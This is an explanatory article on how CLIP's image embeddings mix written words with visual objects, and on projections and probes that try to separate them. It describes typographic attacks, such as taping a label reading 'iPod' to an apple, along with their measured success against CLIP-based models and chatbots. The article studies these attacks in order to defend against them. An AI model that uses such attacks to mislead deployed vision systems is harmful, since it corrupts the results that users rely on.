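# Separating written words from visual objects in CLIP's embedding space

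## CLIP and the difference between a written word and the thing it names

CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training) is a pair of neural networks that turn pictures and short texts into vectors (ordered lists of numbers) called embeddings. OpenAI released the first version in January 2021. The image encoder takes a picture, and the text encoder takes a caption or phrase. Both return embeddings of the same length (512 numbers in the model ViT-B/32), so a computer can compare a picture with a sentence directly.

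Pictures often contain writing, such as shop signs and jar labels. CLIP's image embedding reflects both that writing and the objects around it, and the two can conflict. Since 2022, researchers have tried to use linear algebra to separate the embedding into one part that represents the spelling and another that represents what the picture shows.

### Two encoders and one space

In *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) trained CLIP on 400 million images from the internet, using the text that accompanied them instead of hand-made labels. Some of their image encoders, including ViT-B/32, are vision transformers, which cut the picture into square patches and add one summary slot, the class token. In each layer, several attention heads work in parallel to move information between the patches and the class token. The embedding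 comes from the final state of that token.

Training proceeds in batches of N pairs. The encoders embed all N images and all N captions, and the program computes the similarity of every image with every caption, which gives a table of N × N numbers. Only N of them belong to real pairs. Training adjusts both encoders so that those N similarities rise and the other N² − N fall. Radford and colleagues used batches of 32,768, so each image had to find its own caption among 32,767 wrong ones. The word "contrastive" refers to this: the networks never have to write a caption, only to match one. The measure of similarity is the cosine of the angle between two vectors a and b:

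cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

It is 1 when the vectors point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular, and their lengths make no difference.

Each CLIP encoder ends with a matrix multiplication into the shared space, followed only by rescaling to length one. A linear map applied to the finished embedding can therefore do no more than a different final matrix could have done, and it cannot undo any mixing by the earlier, nonlinear layers.

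A trained CLIP can sort images into classes for which it has had no specific training. This is zero-shot classification. The user writes each class name into a template such as "a photo of a dog", embeds the resulting phrases, and picks the phrase whose embedding lies closest to that of the image. Azuma and Matsui (2023), in *Defense-Prefix for Preventing Typographic Attacks on CLIP*, give the rule as a probability. With x for the image embedding and wᵢ for the text embedding of class i,

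p(class i | x) = exp(cos(wᵢ, x) / τ) / Σⱼ exp(cos(wⱼ, x) / τ)

The temperature τ controls how sharply the probabilities react to differences in cosine. It is learned during training, but Radford and colleagues capped its effect so that it never multiplies the cosines by more than 100. At that cap, a cosine only 0.03 higher makes one class about twenty times as probable as another. A small difference between vectors can therefore produce a probability close to 1.

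### The apple with a paper label

The best-known failure of this procedure involves a Granny Smith apple. CLIP classifies the apple correctly, but when someone tapes a piece of paper reading "iPod" to it, CLIP classifies it as an iPod with near certainty, as Rohin Shah recounted in the Alignment Newsletter in 2021. The experiment comes from *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (Goh, Olah and colleagues, 2021). *Disentangling visual and written concepts in CLIP* (Materzyńska, Torralba and Bau, 2022), which introduced the projection method, describes the same experiment with "iPad" on the paper.

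A typographic attack is writing placed in an image that makes the model name the written word instead of the object. OpenAI used the term when it announced the finding in March 2021, and noted that such attacks require only pen and paper. *Towards Robustness against Typographic Attack with Training-free Concept Localization* (Liu, Ye and colleagues, 2026) defines a model as vulnerable if, across a set of images, it gives the written label far more often than the true one once the text is added. Researchers usually report the share of objects named correctly without the misleading text (clean accuracy) and with it (attacked accuracy).

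The weakness persists in models newer than those in which OpenAI found it. *SCAM* (Westerhoff, Purelku and colleagues, 2026) tested 99 models of the CLIP type on 1,162 photographs of objects, each with an unrelated word handwritten on a sticky note beside it, and on clean versions with the writing covered. On average, accuracy was 26 percentage points lower when the writing was visible. OpenAI's ViT-L/14 fell from 99.14% to 40.14%, which is below the 50% expected from chance, since the test offered only two answers, the object and the attack word. Some chatbots that accept images inherit the problem because they process pictures through a CLIP encoder. One small LLaVA model, built on a version of the same ViT-L/14, dropped from 98.09% to 39.50%. A much larger LLaVA with the same encoder still scored 84.85% with the writing visible, and OpenAI's GPT-4o lost less than three points. A capable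 language model can evidently compensate for many of the encoder's errors.

Materzyńska and colleagues suggest that an image encoder learns to read because text in photographs tends to appear next to the thing it names, on packaging and signs, so the word and the object predict the same caption in the training data. *Parrot Captions Teach CLIP to Spot Text* (2023) emphasises captions that repeat the words visible in the image, where reading is the easiest way to find the right caption. The two explanations are compatible, but a caption that copies a sign rewards recognising the letters whether or not the object is in the picture.

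Shah objected at the time that the test forces CLIP to choose one class name for a picture that contains both an apple and the word "iPod", and that "an apple with a note on it" is not among the options. CLIP's errors on this test therefore don't show that it cannot tell an apple from an iPod. Shah later reported that better-worded prompts considerably reduced the errors. If that is right, the embedding contains information about both the apple and the label, even though the chosen class name reflects only one of them. Any attempt to separate the two depends on the embedding retaining both.

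### Letters, strings and meanings

"What the writing says" is too loose a description of what must be removed from an embedding, because the embedding may encode several kinds of information about a word. A word image is a picture that contains only a rendered word on a white background. The embedding of a word image of "crane" may encode how the letters look, including their typeface, size and color. It may also encode the string c-r-a-n-e, which is the same in every typeface but changes if any letter changes. Finally, it may encode the word's meaning, which could be a bird or a machine on a building site.

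CLIP shows traces of all of these. In a raw comparison, the common look of word images hides almost everything else. For one pair of words, Goh and colleagues measured a cosine of about 0.98 between the raw vectors for the word images. For a nearly identical pair, it was 0.52 after they subtracted the average over 10,000 English words, which removed the shared look of black text on white. They also found a unit that captures string identity with very little meaning. It responds to the ending "-ing", roughly according to how many letters separate a string from it, even when the text is rotated or resized. A random string such as "vfnpcd" has a look and an identity but no meaning, so it is useful for testing whether a model can read without help from vocabulary.

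Meaning shows up in attacks whose text is not the name of the target class. When Goh and colleagues pasted the word "trash" over photographs from ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled images, a classifier built on CLIP chose "waste container" for 95.4% of them. The word "meow" produced "Siamese cat" in 46.5%. No comparison of letters could give those answers. (Goh and colleagues attribute them to multimodal neurons, units that respond both to a thing and to its written name.)

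An image of a written word should resemble a photograph of the object it names only because the two share a meaning. A photograph of a crane, the bird, has no typeface or sequence of letters, so the directions that encode those properties don't describe it. The caption "a crane" suits the photograph and may also suit a picture of a sign that bears the word. If both images have that caption, training pulls their embeddings towards it and so towards each other. Some overlap between a word and its object is therefore expected in a model that works as intended.

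The overlap also makes separation hard. If the written word "iPod" changed the embedding in exactly the same way as an actual iPod, no operation on the finished embedding could remove the effect of the word and keep the effect of the object. A method that works on the output can succeed only to the extent that written words change the embedding in directions that objects do not.

### Subspaces, projections and probes

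Describing concepts as directions depends on the Linear Representation Hypothesis, which Liu and colleagues adopt. It assumes that a vector inside a network is approximately a sum of concept directions, each multiplied by how strongly the concept is present.

A subspace is the set of all vectors that one can build by stretching and adding a few chosen directions u₁, …, uₖ:

S = { a₁u₁ + … + aₖuₖ }, for any numbers a₁, …, aₖ

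A line through the origin is a subspace with k = 1, and a plane through the origin has k = 2. In CLIP ViT-B/32, k can be any whole number up to 512.

A projection keeps the part of a vector that lies in the subspace and drops the rest. If the directions are perpendicular to one another and have length one, and U is the matrix with these directions as its columns, then

Px = UUᵀx

which is the form that *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025) uses. The result is the point of the subspace nearest to x, and the remainder, x − Px, is perpendicular to it. Projecting a second time changes nothing.

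A linear probe is a simple classifier trained on embeddings to test whether some piece of information can be read from them:

answer "yes" if w · x + b > 0

Training a probe finds the weights w and the offset b without changing the network. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, introduced probes to compare the layers of a network and found that classes become easier to separate linearly from one layer to the next. Zero-shot classification is similar, except that the text encoder supplies the weights that a probe must learn from examples.

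An invented example with four perpendicular directions shows how a projection can correct the classification of an apple labelled "iPod". The directions represent fruit, device, the letters of "iPod" and the letters of "apple". The image embedding of the labelled apple is (0.6, 0, 0.8, 0), with more lettering than fruit. The text embedding for "iPod" is (0, 0.6, 0.8, 0) and the one for "apple" is (0.8, 0, 0, 0.6). The image's cosine is 0.64 with "iPod" and 0.48 with "apple", so it is misclassified as an iPod. Projecting all three vectors onto the fruit and device directions reduces the image to (0.6, 0). Its cosine is then 1 with "apple" and 0 with "iPod", so it is classified correctly.

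The paper label could instead act through its meaning, adding 0.8 to the device direction and nothing to the letter directions. The image is then (0.6, 0.8, 0, 0). After the same projection, "iPod" still leads by 0.8 to 0.6, so the projection doesn't help even though it works exactly as intended. Experiments are needed to determine how closely real embeddings resemble either case.

### What "separated" can mean

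Researchers who report that CLIP separates written words from objects may mean any of several things. The weakest claim is that one probe can recover the written word and another the object, with each probe staying accurate when the other's target changes. Both probes can succeed even if they use overlapping directions in the embedding space, in which case removing one signal damages the other.

To be removable apart, the spelling has to go while the object stays. The literature on concept erasure, which studies how to delete one property from a set of vectors, has an exact standard for the first half of this. Linear guardedness means that no linear predictor can recover the property any better than a constant guess would. For a projection P, *LEACE* (2023) gives the necessary and sufficient condition

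PΣ = 0

where Σ is the covariance between the embeddings and the property. In words, P must delete every direction in which the vectors vary together with the property. The condition leaves open what P keeps, and the perpendicular projection above is in general not the gentlest choice. An oblique one can satisfy the same condition and move the vectors less.

*Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) points out two gaps in the standard. A nonlinear predictor, such as a small neural network, may still recover information that no linear predictor can, so "removed" only means removed for a certain kind of predictor. The guarantee also covers only the data used to fit the eraser and does not automatically extend to new data. For example, a spelling direction estimated from one typeface may miss some of what another typeface adds.

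The third possibility is that the network processes words and objects in different components before combining them in the embedding. In *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits*, a later paper from the same University of Virginia group, Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026) report evidence for this. They find that some attention heads respond mostly to rendered text ("lexical shape") and others to objects ("semantic shape"). Turning the lexical heads' attention away from the image patches raised accuracy under typographic attack by up to 46.9% and lowered accuracy on ordinary images by at most about 1%. The division is incomplete, and the method leaves heads in the middle of the range unassigned. Separate processing also doesn't guarantee that a projection will separate words from objects at the output, because a transformer adds its heads' contributions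 together and two heads with different functions can write into the same directions.

Any proposed split raises three questions, and the first is how cleanly it separates written words from visual objects. Materzyńska and colleagues concluded in 2022 that their projections separate spelling from visual processing cleanly. When Azuma and Matsui ran the published projection a year later, accuracy on photographs of real typographic attacks rose from 46.82% to 63.61%, but average accuracy on ten ordinary datasets fell from 61.55% to 49.50%. The twelve-point loss on ordinary images suggests that the projection removed more than spelling.

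Splitting CLIP's embedding into a part for written words and a part for visual objects can be useful even if the split is imperfect. Someone sorting photographs of fruit needs only the object part, because they don't have to read the price labels, while someone searching for a street sign by its wording needs the word part. Many pictures, such as those of shop fronts, require both.

We don't yet know how far the split generalizes beyond the fonts, scripts and languages used to find it, but there is reason to expect problems. The 2022 projections come from English words and random strings in the Latin alphabet. CLIP's training data was also mostly English, and although the model recognises Arabic, Chinese and Japanese writing as such, Goh and colleagues found no case in which it connected a word in a non-Latin script with its meaning.

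## How written words appear in CLIP's image embeddings before any separation

Before training any projection, Materzyńska and colleagues measured how much the unmodified CLIP model mixes writing with objects. In separate tests, they found that CLIP connects a written word with photographs of what the word names, and that it can read strings that don't name anything. Related experiments up to October 2026 support both findings and suggest that a word's spelling shapes its embedding more strongly than its meaning does.

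### Matching photographs to written names

Ordinary zero-shot classification compares a photograph's embedding with text embeddings. In their first test, Materzyńska and colleagues instead rendered each class name as an image of the word, ran it through the image encoder, and assigned each photograph to the class whose word image had the closest embedding. A photograph of a playground was classified correctly if its embedding was closest to the embedding of the word image for "playground". CLIP was not trained to compare images with each other, because its training compares images only with captions.

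The method named 15.58% of photographs correctly on Places365, which has 365 scene classes, and 10.58% on ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes. Zero-shot classification with the text encoder and equally plain class names reached 37.25% on Places365 and 56.72% on ImageNet. The published table lists random-guessing accuracy as 0.1% for Places365 and 0.27% for ImageNet, but these figures appear to be swapped, since one in 365 is about 0.27% and one in 1,000 is 0.1%. With the figures exchanged, the method's accuracy was about 57 times chance on Places365 and about 106 times chance on ImageNet.

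These scores depend only on which word image came closest. The look that all word images share changes every cosine by roughly the same amount, so it hardly affects the ranking. A small component of shared meaning is enough to determine which word image ranks first. The test detects such a component well but doesn't measure its size.

Some matches may also have nothing to do with meaning. A photograph of a product can show its name on the packaging, and the letters alone could produce the match. CLIP might also respond to the rough shape of a word that often appears near an object. Karki, Vázquez and Kementchedjhieva (2026), in *Reading Between the Layers*, tested the second possibility on a CLIP-type encoder with about a billion parameters. For 90 pairs of words, they compared photographs with the correct class name and with an unrelated word one letter away, such as "horse" and "house".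 In the early and middle layers, the two words were about equally similar to the photograph. In the deepest layers, the correct name was more similar, so the match does depend on which word it is.

Karki and colleagues also trained classifiers on photographs and tested them on rendered class names in varied fonts and sizes, and then did the reverse. The classifiers transferred between photographs and words only in CLIP. DINO and MAE, two encoders of similar size that learn from images without captions, recognised objects and words well but scored near chance on the transfer. At that size, an encoder can evidently recognise both a horse and the word "horse" without connecting them.

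### Reading strings that mean nothing

The second test by Materzyńska and colleagues also used the text encoder. They made word images of 20,000 English words and 20,000 nonsense strings of three to eight random letters. Given a word image, CLIP had to find the matching string among 20,000 text embeddings. It succeeded for 76.38% of the real words and 61.77% of the nonsense strings. When CLIP had to match a string to its word image instead, the scores were 91.46% and 79.19%. A random guess would be right 0.005% of the time.

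Memorisation is unlikely to explain how CLIP handles the nonsense strings. There are about 209 billion possible strings of eight letters, and CLIP trained on 400 million images, so most of the longer strings in the test were probably not in its training data. The strings also have no meaning for CLIP to use. The image embedding must therefore encode something about the letters and their order, in a form that the text embedding of the same string shares. This also means that at least some of CLIP's letter processing must be separate from its processing of meaning.

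The gap of almost 15 points in favor of real words suggests that the separation is incomplete. Both encoders can represent a real word's meaning as well as its spelling, and both meaning and spelling contribute to the cosine similarity used to find the match. However, real words also contain familiar letter sequences. The text encoder splits its input into fragments that are common in ordinary writing, so it splits a random string into more fragments, and less common ones. Some of the gap may come from this familiarity, so the gap is weaker evidence of overlap than the match between words and photographs.

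The same researchers also wrote random words and nonsense strings on ImageNet photographs and searched for the nearest neighbors of the resulting embeddings. Among some 20,000 word images, the nearest neighbor showed the same string in 98.87% of cases for real words and 95.64% for nonsense. Among clean photographs, the nearest neighbor was the original in about 90% of cases. A single embedding is thus specific enough to identify both the writing and the photograph under it. The writing still reduced zero-shot accuracy on the objects from 56.72% to 33.04%, even though random strings seldom name one of the candidate classes.

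### Units that respond to a thing and its name

In 2005, neuroscientists reported cells in the human brain that responded to photographs of the actress Halle Berry, to drawings of her and to her written name. In *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, Goh and colleagues describe similar units in CLIP. They mostly studied RN50x4, a CLIP model with a convolutional image encoder, and looked at its last convolutional layer. One unit responds to a picture of a spider, to the written word "spider" and to the comic-book character Spider-Man. According to OpenAI's summary of the work, another responds to both piggy banks and the string "$$$". Pasting dollar signs over ImageNet photographs led CLIP to label 36.4% of them "piggy bank".

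A projection can't separate a spider from the word "spider" using such a unit's activity alone, because either one can cause it. But the two may activate many of the thousands of other units differently, and a projection can still use the combined pattern to distinguish them. Goh and colleagues found a few units in the same layer that respond mainly to letter patterns. They suspect that these units help CLIP represent text it can't fully read, much as a child spells out an unknown word.

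A word's nearest neighbors reflect both kinds of unit. After the average over many word images was subtracted, the nearest neighbors of "France" included "French" and "Paris", which are related in meaning, but also "Francis" and "Pairs", which mainly look similar. The arithmetic familiar from word embeddings trained on text, in which "king" minus "man" plus "woman" gives "queen", also worked in some cases, provided that the spelling units were masked first. Removing some spelling information therefore left relations of meaning intact, at least in these examples.

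Gjølbye, Mason and colleagues (2026) measured this mixture in *Vision Transformers Learn Word Meaning from Images Alone*. They wrote each word on 96 photographs without text, and from each image's vector they subtracted the vector for the same photograph with the word's letters scrambled. They averaged these differences and subtracted the mean over the vocabulary, which left a direction specific to the word. In a base-sized CLIP, the three nearest neighbors of "germany" were "berlin", "austria" and "poland", while those of "porsche" were "porch", "perch" and "epoch".

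For 150 words they compared a synonym with a lookalike one letter away, such as "flashlight" and "touch" for "torch". The synonym was among the ten nearest of 1,560 candidates for 20.0% of the words, and the lookalike for 85.3%. An untrained network found the synonym for only 0.7%, so CLIP does represent meaning, but similar spelling draws words together far more reliably. (Captions are not the only possible source of the meaning. Gjølbye and colleagues found comparable structure in the two largest DINOv3 models, which train on images alone.)

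### Words that override pictures

Lemesle, Sawayama and colleagues (2022) concluded in *Language-biased image classification* that CLIP's image encoder doesn't represent written words and pictures in a shared semantic code, which seems to contradict the findings on multimodal units. They borrowed their method from psychology experiments in which people take longer to categorise a picture when a wrong word is written across it, and longer still when the word is close in meaning to the picture. Psychologists infer that words and pictures activate common representations of meaning, which then compete.

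To test CLIP for the same pattern, they wrote each of 150 words in red on 274 images. Twelve of the words were broad categories, such as "animal", and 138 were specific, such as "dog". CLIP (ViT-B/32) then chose a label either from the broad words or from the specific ones. The table gives the share of images whose label changed when the word was added, and the share of changed labels that fitted the written word.

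| Word on the image | Labels offered | Label changed | New label fitted the word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broad | Broad | 92.77% | 99.28% |
| Specific | Specific | 73.97% | 93.49% |
| Broad | Specific | 41.24% | 45.70% |
| Specific | Broad | 28.29% | 36.30% |

In the last two rows, the written word was not among the options. If CLIP answered "animal" for an image marked "dog", it must have used the word's meaning. But most of the changed labels in those rows didn't fit the word, so some of the effect is disruption unrelated to the word's meaning. In a separate comparison, the word "animal" changed 57.66% of labels. The invented words "atipol" and "alipil" changed 26.64% and 28.46%, and the unpronounceable "mzwxnmsczp" changed 18.25%.

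Lemesle and colleagues based their conclusion about the semantic code on two further analyses. In the first, they tested whether CLIP, like people, is more easily misled by related words. They measured how similar in meaning the added word was to the original label, and found that the distribution of similarities was about the same whether or not the label had changed.

This result rules out a human-like pattern of interference, but it is compatible with a shared code, as a simplified calculation shows. Suppose that a photograph's embedding points exactly along the text direction y of its class, and that a written word adds a times the direction w of its own class. The image is then x = y + aw. If y and w have length one and their cosine is s, the two scores are

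x · y = 1 + as

x · w = s + a

The written word's label scores higher if s + a > 1 + as, which is the same as (a − 1)(1 − s) > 0. Because s is below 1, this holds whenever a > 1, so the similarity of the two meanings has no effect on which label scores higher, even though the word and the object share a code completely in this model. Real embeddings are much messier, but the finding can't by itself show that the codes are separate.

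In the second analysis, which leaves less room for other explanations, Lemesle and colleagues computed the similarity of every pair among 156 images, first without writing and then with the same word on all of them. The writing made all the images more alike, but the clusters of faces, animals and other categories remained, and they looked much the same whether the word was "animal" or "person". Plain photographs of animals were no closer to the images marked "animal" than other photographs were. If the written word had moved images strongly towards real animals, the animal photographs should have been closer.

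The methods differ in how small an effect they can detect. Lemesle and colleagues looked for blocks in a matrix of raw cosine similarities. Goh and colleagues subtracted what all word images have in common before comparing words, and the photograph-matching test needed the right name to lead only slightly. A modest component of shared meaning would appear in these last two tests but could be invisible in the raw cosines. Most plausibly, a written word and its object share some directions, but most of what the word adds to the embedding lies in other directions. This is more encouraging for a projection than one would expect from the multimodal units alone.

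Changing the prompt also helps show that writing doesn't erase the picture. With specific words and labels, CLIP's label changed for 73.97% of images under the usual prompt, "a photo of a [label]". The rate fell to 34.92% when Lemesle and colleagues used prompts that also mentioned the written word and described it as lying over a picture of the object. It rose to 88.22% when they put "a text that says" before the label. The image embeddings were the same for every prompt, so much of the information about the object was still there when CLIP gave the wrong answer, as Shah implied in objecting to the apple test.

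### Where words and objects become readable

In *Dyslexify*, Hufe, Venhoff and colleagues (2025) traced information about objects and written words through the network. They wrote the name of a wrong class at a random place on each image in ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet. At every layer, they trained two linear probes on the class token, one to identify the object and one to identify the written class. They repeated this for five sizes of OpenCLIP, an open reproduction of CLIP, from ViT-B to ViT-bigG.

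In the final layer, the probe for the written class was more than 99% accurate in every model. Its accuracy was poor in the early layers and rose abruptly in the second half of the network, while the object probe improved gradually from layer to layer. Karki and colleagues found a compatible order in their CLIP model. Object recognition rose steeply from about 40% of the way through the network and word recognition from about 60%, but transfer between photographs and written names became noticeable only after 90%. CLIP apparently recognises the word before connecting it with the object. Liu and colleagues found the clearest division between attention heads for text and for objects similarly late, in the last fifth of the layers.

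The sudden rise comes from attention. Hufe and colleagues found that the accuracy of both probes tends to go up after an attention step. It tends to go down after the feed-forward blocks in between, which process each token separately. In ViT-B, the number of dimensions needed to capture 95% of the variation in the class token mostly follows the same pattern, so these blocks seem to compress the information or discard some of it. (The researchers later switched off the attention heads that carry the text, as a defense against typographic attacks.)

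### Why a readable word may not be removable

An accuracy of 99% means that the written class is easy to find in the class token, but the probe had to distinguish only 100 familiar names. The accuracy also doesn't show whether other information uses the same directions. Suppose that an image vector is pu + qv, where u and v are unit vectors in an object direction and a text direction, and p and q are the strengths of the two signals. Without noise, separate probes can recover p and q exactly as long as u and v are not parallel. But if their cosine is 0.8, a perpendicular projection that deletes v leaves only 60% of the length of the object signal, since √(1 − 0.8²) = 0.6. An oblique projection could delete v and preserve u here, but with hundreds of objects and thousands of words, some directions may carry both kinds of signal.

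The embedding may also encode the word along several directions. A probe can succeed using only one of them, so deleting the direction it found can leave enough information for a new probe to read the word. To test removal, researchers have to apply the projection meant to remove the word, train a new probe on the result, and check how many objects CLIP still names correctly.

A probe can also score well without detecting writing in general. Hufe and colleagues trained a linear probe to tell ordinary ImageNet-100 images from copies with added text, and it separated the two sets perfectly. But many of the ordinary images contained real writing, such as watermarks, and the probe still classified them as having no text. It had learned to recognise the artificial lettering. Deleting the direction it learned would remove signs of that lettering but could leave the writing on a shop front largely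 untouched.

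## Training one projection for spelling and one for visual meaning

Materzyńska and colleagues looked for whole subspaces, rather than the single direction found by a probe that detects artificial lettering. They trained two matrices that each map CLIP's 512 numbers to a smaller set. The "learn to spell" matrix gives the spelling subspace, in which a word image should lie close to its string of letters. The "forget to spell" matrix gives the visual subspace, in which a photograph should have almost the same position with and without writing on it. The researchers kept CLIP fixed and computed all the embeddings in advance, so training adjusts only the entries of one matrix, 32,768 for spelling and 131,072 for the visual part.

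### The five-part training examples

Each training example is a tuple of five items, (xᵢ, yᵢ, xₜ, yₜ, xᵢₜ). An invented case could look like this:

- xᵢ: a photograph of a beagle
- yᵢ: the text "an image of beagle"
- xₜ: a word image of "economics"
- yₜ: the text "economics"
- xᵢₜ: the same photograph with "economics" drawn on it

The photographs and class names come from ImageNet. The strings come from a list of 202,587 lowercase English words, each 3 to 10 letters long. Materzyńska and colleagues trained on 182,329 of them and kept 20,258 for validation, so the validation scores for reading cover only words absent from training. In half of the tuples, a nonsense string of 3 to 10 random Latin letters replaces the word. Training on these tuples favors directions that represent letters rather than meaning.

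The string is unrelated to the photograph and, because it comes from a large vocabulary, seldom names one of ImageNet's 1,000 classes. The training data therefore contains few typographic attacks in the strict sense, where the text names a wrong class. The projection can defend against these attacks only if it generalizes from examples like "economics" on a beagle to ones like "iPod" on an apple.

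The published description leaves out the typeface, size and position of the drawn strings. Anyone repeating the experiment has to choose them, and the choice may affect which directions the matrix keeps.

### Six losses with opposite signs

Training applies a contrastive loss, of the kind used to train CLIP, to pairs of items from the tuple. For a batch of N pairs (aₖ, bₖ), the program first computes the similarity of every a with every b after multiplying both by the matrix W:

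sₖₗ = cos(Waₖ, Wbₗ) / τ

The loss is then

L = −(1/2N) Σₖ [ log( exp(sₖₖ) / Σₗ exp(sₖₗ) ) + log( exp(sₖₖ) / Σₗ exp(sₗₖ) ) ]

The first logarithm measures how well each a picks out its own b, and the second how well each b picks out its own a. The loss is close to 0 when all the matches are clear. When all candidates score equally, it is log 128, or about 4.85, for a batch of 128. Materzyńska and colleagues say only that they follow CLIP's training procedure, so anyone repeating the work also has to choose the temperature τ, for which CLIP's learned value is the natural choice.

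The five items yield six useful pairs. Three of them (losses L3, L4 and L5) test spelling, and the other three (L1, L2 and L6) test whether the embedding still represents the object. The last two columns of the table give the role of each loss in the final models.

| Loss | Pair | Spelling projection | Visual projection |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | photo with string, clean photo | maximise | minimise |
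| L2 | clean photo, class label | omit | minimise |
| L3 | photo with string, string as text | minimise | omit |
| L4 | word image, string as text | minimise | omit |
| L5 | photo with string, word image | minimise | maximise |
| L6 | photo with string, class label | omit | minimise |

The order of the losses within each group is inferred from how the scores change as the researchers add one loss at a time. This order affects the final models only through L1 and L5, because each model minimises all three losses in its own group and maximises only one from the other. L1's identity is fairly clear, since training on it alone matched 99.02% of the photographs containing a real word with their clean originals. The evidence for L5 is weaker. Adding it to the visual training cut the share of those photographs matched with the right word image from 21.21% to 9.14%, whereas adding L3 afterwards raised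 the share slightly.

The general formulas use all six losses and a penalty R(W), whose weight is γ:

L_spell = L3 + L4 + L5 − L1 − L2 − L6 + γR(W)

L_forget = L1 + L2 + L6 − L3 − L4 − L5 + γR(W)

The researchers dropped some of the subtracted losses because this improved the results. With the full spelling formula, for example, the right string came first for 81.13% of photographs bearing a real word, compared with 90.30% for the final version. The final spelling model keeps one subtracted loss, but leaving it out changes each reading score by less than a tenth of a point.

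If the visual subspace contained no information about writing, a photograph with a string of text on it would be about equally similar to all 128 word images in the batch, and the loss would stay near 4.85. Training to maximise the loss can push it higher by making the correct word image less similar than the wrong ones, but only if the subspace retains some information about the writing. This inverted information would count as leakage, and a test that checks only the nearest match would miss it.

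Materzyńska and colleagues used Adam, a standard optimiser that adapts the step size for each parameter, with batches of 128 and γ = 0.5. The learning rate began at 0.0001 and halved every 4,000 steps. Training lasted one epoch, which is one pass through ImageNet's roughly 1.28 million training photographs. That takes about 10,000 steps, so the rate halved twice. In a random batch, about 12% of the photographs share a class with at least one other. Photographs in the same class have identical label texts, so the losses that involve class labels can't reach zero even with a perfect projection.

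### The orthogonality penalty and the shape of the matrix

The penalty is

R(W) = ‖I − WWᵀ‖

where I is the identity matrix. Suppose that W has k rows and 512 columns, with one direction w₁, …, wₖ in each row. The entry of WWᵀ in row i and column j is then the product wᵢ · wⱼ. The penalty is zero exactly when every direction has length one and is perpendicular to all the others. In that case WᵀW is a perpendicular projection onto the subspace, and Wx lists the k coordinates of the projected vector. Cosines between these short lists are the same as cosines between the projected vectors in the full space.

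Materzyńska and colleagues describe their spelling matrix W as 512 × 64. With those dimensions, WWᵀ would be a 512 × 512 matrix of rank at most 64, which cannot equal the identity. The formula makes sense if W has 64 rows and 512 columns. The discrepancy is probably notational, because some programs store such a matrix transposed.

If the norm were squared, the shape would make no difference to training. *Orthogonal Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019) proves that, for any matrix K, the squared penalties on KKᵀ and KᵀK differ only by a constant, which is 512 − 64 = 448 for these sizes. But the 2022 formula doesn't square the norm. Let e be the penalty for the 64 × 512 shape, which measures deviation from perpendicular unit directions using the usual norm (the root of the sum of squared entries). The penalty for the 512 × 64 shape is then √(448 + e²). When e grows from 0 to 1, the first penalty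 rises by 1 and the second by only 0.024. A programmer who used the wrong shape would therefore get a penalty with the right minimum but a very small gradient near it.

Even in the right shape, a penalty encourages perpendicular directions but does not guarantee them, as *Infeasible Deterministic, Stochastic, and Variance-Reduction Algorithms for Optimization under Orthogonality Constraints* (2023) points out. If the weight is too small, the final matrix can be far from orthogonal, and if it is too large, the optimisation becomes badly conditioned and hard to solve. WWᵀ is therefore worth computing after training. If it is not close to the identity, a standard routine such as QR decomposition can replace the rows with perpendicular ones that span the same subspace, although the cosines will change somewhat.

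The penalty pushes all k singular values of W, the factors by which it stretches vectors along its main directions, towards 1. Each direction in the space is then either fully kept or fully dropped, and training determines only which ones are kept. *Aligning Visual Contrastive learning models via Preference Optimization* (Afzali, Khodabandeh and colleagues, 2024) uses a less constrained linear map. It trains the map on preferred and rejected labels, with typographic attacks as one application, and adjusts the map's singular values to control the model's behavior. This could weaken a direction that carries both writing and object information instead of removing it.

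### Why 64 dimensions for spelling and 256 for objects

A matrix with all 512 dimensions can't separate anything under this penalty. If W is square and WWᵀ = I, then WᵀW = I as well, and for any two embeddings x and y

(Wx) · (Wy) = xᵀWᵀWy = x · y

An orthogonal W that keeps all 512 dimensions only rotates or reflects the space. Lengths and cosines stay the same, so none of the six losses can improve. Materzyńska and colleagues found nearly the same reading accuracy with 512 dimensions as with unmodified CLIP. Any separation therefore has to come from discarding dimensions with a smaller matrix.

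To choose the size for spelling, they trained matrices with 32 to 512 dimensions in steps of 32, using only L4, and measured how often a word image of a nonsense string led to the right text. Accuracy peaked at 64 dimensions and fell steadily on either side. At that size, it was 87.58% for the 20,258 nonsense strings in the validation set, compared with 61.88% for CLIP's full 512-dimensional embedding. The smaller matrix is probably more accurate because the cosine similarity of full embeddings also depends on things that don't help identify a string, such as the look that word images share, and the smaller matrix drops many of them.

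The researchers conclude that 64 dimensions are enough for recognising written text. The other 448 dimensions may still contain spelling information. The best size also depends on the test. On cropped photographs of words, which the training data didn't include, a 128-dimensional projection was more accurate than the 64-dimensional one.

For the visual projection, they chose 256 dimensions because this size worked best for matching a photograph with words on it to its clean original. A projection could do well on this test yet lose much of the information needed for classification, because background, lighting and camera angle might be enough to find the original among thousands of photographs. The visual projection trained on L1 alone found over 99% of the originals but classified only 41.30% of clean ImageNet photographs correctly, compared with 56.72% for CLIP. Adding the two losses that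 use class labels raised this accuracy to 51.52%. A user who mainly wants zero-shot classification might do better to choose the size by accuracy on clean and attacked photographs.

### Training without the penalty

When Materzyńska and colleagues set γ to zero and retrained the final visual model, its accuracy on clean ImageNet photographs fell from 50.37% to 12.89%. It matched only 23.48% of photographs with real words on them to their originals, down from 97.84%. In an image generation test, the pictures collapsed into one red pattern. The spelling projection's accuracy at matching word images of nonsense strings to text fell less, from 88.15% to 79.86%, and was still well above CLIP's own score.

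Cosine similarity explains how this can happen. Multiplying the whole matrix by ten changes no cosine, but multiplying a single row by ten makes that direction's contribution to the dot product a hundred times larger, because both vectors being compared are scaled. Without the penalty, training can stretch a few directions until they determine almost every similarity and CLIP's finer distinctions have little influence. The penalty still lets training delete directions, but it keeps the remaining ones in the same proportions as in CLIP.

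The experiment doesn't show that every projection of this kind needs the penalty. The researchers published results for only two weights, 0 and 0.5, and removed the penalty only from models that also maximise a loss. Maximising is a likely cause of the damage, because without the penalty the matrix can stretch and keep raising the subtracted loss well past the level of random guessing. A visual projection trained only to minimise L1, L2 and L6 might be damaged less without the penalty, but the published comparisons don't include one.

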